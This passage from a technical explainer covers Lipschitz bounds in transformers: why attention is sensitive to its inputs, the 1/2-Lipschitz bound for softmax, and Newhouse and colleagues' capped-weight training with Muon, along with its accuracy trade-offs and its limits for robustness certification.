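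Suppose three tokens have the values 0, $a$ and $-a$, and every trained weight is 1. All of the first token's scores are 0, so it gives each token an attention weight of 1/3 and its output is 0. If the first token rises slightly to $\delta$, its scores with the other two become $\delta a$ and $-\delta a$. Its attention shifts towards $a$, and its output rises by about $\delta(2a^2+1)/3$. The slope is 67 when $a = 10$ and about 6,667 when $a = 100$. Because it grows with $a^2$, no single number bounds it for all inputs.

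The sensitivity grows because attention scores are products of inputs, not because of the softmax function. Nair (2025) proved in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that the Lipschitz constant of softmax is 1/2 for every $p$-norm, where earlier work had usually assumed 1. One alternative version of attention rescales the vectors before multiplying them so that the scores stay bounded. Nair's result halves part of the known bound for this version, but the bound still grows with the square of the number of tokens.

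### Transformers with capped weights

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained transformers with capped weights throughout. They removed layer normalisation, which rescales each token and can amplify small differences without limit. They divided the attention scores by the vector dimension $d$ instead of the usual $\sqrt d$, which gives attention a constant of 1 if the tokens have a root-mean-square size of at most 1. In a network of $N$ layers, they also replaced each residual block $x + g(x)$ with

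$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x + \frac{1}{N}\,g(x).$$

If $g$ has constant 1, so does this block, and the product bound for ten blocks is 1 instead of 1024. But if $g$ has constant 5, each block's bound is $0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4$, and the product for ten blocks is about 29. The bound therefore still grows quickly with depth when the caps on $g$'s constant exceed 1.

Muon, the optimiser they chose, makes it easier to control the weights. Each of its updates has a spectral norm no larger than the learning rate $\eta$. If weight decay also shrinks the matrix by a factor of $1-\lambda\eta$ at each step, the norm can grow only until the two effects balance:

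$$w = (1-\lambda\eta)\,w + \eta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

A decay of 0.1 therefore keeps the spectral norm at or below 10. AdamW, a common version of Adam with weight decay, offers no such guarantee because the spectral norm of its updates has no fixed limit.

Newhouse and colleagues also designed a "soft cap" for use with Muon. It changes each singular value $s$ to $s - \alpha s^3$, then adds $\alpha$ times the cube of the result. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a singular value of 1 falls to about 0.973, while a value of 0.1 hardly changes. The soft cap therefore mainly shrinks the largest singular values, whereas layer-wise projection rescales them all.

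In 2,400 small training runs, Muon gave lower validation losses and lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW. Two fully connected networks, with Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8, both classified 45% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but the one with the lower bound stayed accurate under larger adversarial changes. The two networks also used different optimisers, so the lower bound may not fully explain the greater robustness.

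A small transformer trained on Shakespeare's text with a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached a validation loss of 1.29, against 1.47 for a public baseline, but that baseline used a different optimiser and may have been poorly tuned. The best loss, 1.20, came from a network with a bound of about 6.

On internet text, the constraint reduced accuracy much more. The table gives results for transformers with 145 million parameters. Accuracy is the share of tokens the network predicts correctly.

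| Cap on each weight matrix | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Validation accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard baseline) | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8, soft cap | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

With a meaningful Lipschitz bound of 10, the network's accuracy was little more than half the baseline's. It matched the baseline only with a bound of $10^{264}$ and four times as much training text. The tighter constraint is unlikely to have reduced overfitting in return for the lost accuracy. The training runs used only a fraction of a very large text collection, so there was little repeated text to memorise and little overfitting to prevent.

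The bound of $10^{264}$ is probably far above the true Lipschitz constant. It assumes the worst case at every layer, while the largest activation over 393,000 tokens was only 160. The experiment shows how much accuracy this design loses when the product bound is kept small, but it does not establish how smooth an accurate language model can be, because Newhouse and colleagues did not apply tighter estimation methods.

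The caps did help optimisation. The modified transformer diverged during training without them but trained stably with them, even without layer normalisation. This benefit would exist even if smoothness had no effect on generalisation.

As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz constraints on transformers better suited to stabilising training than to certification. LipNeXt, the largest of the certified image networks, uses design ideas from transformers but does not use attention.
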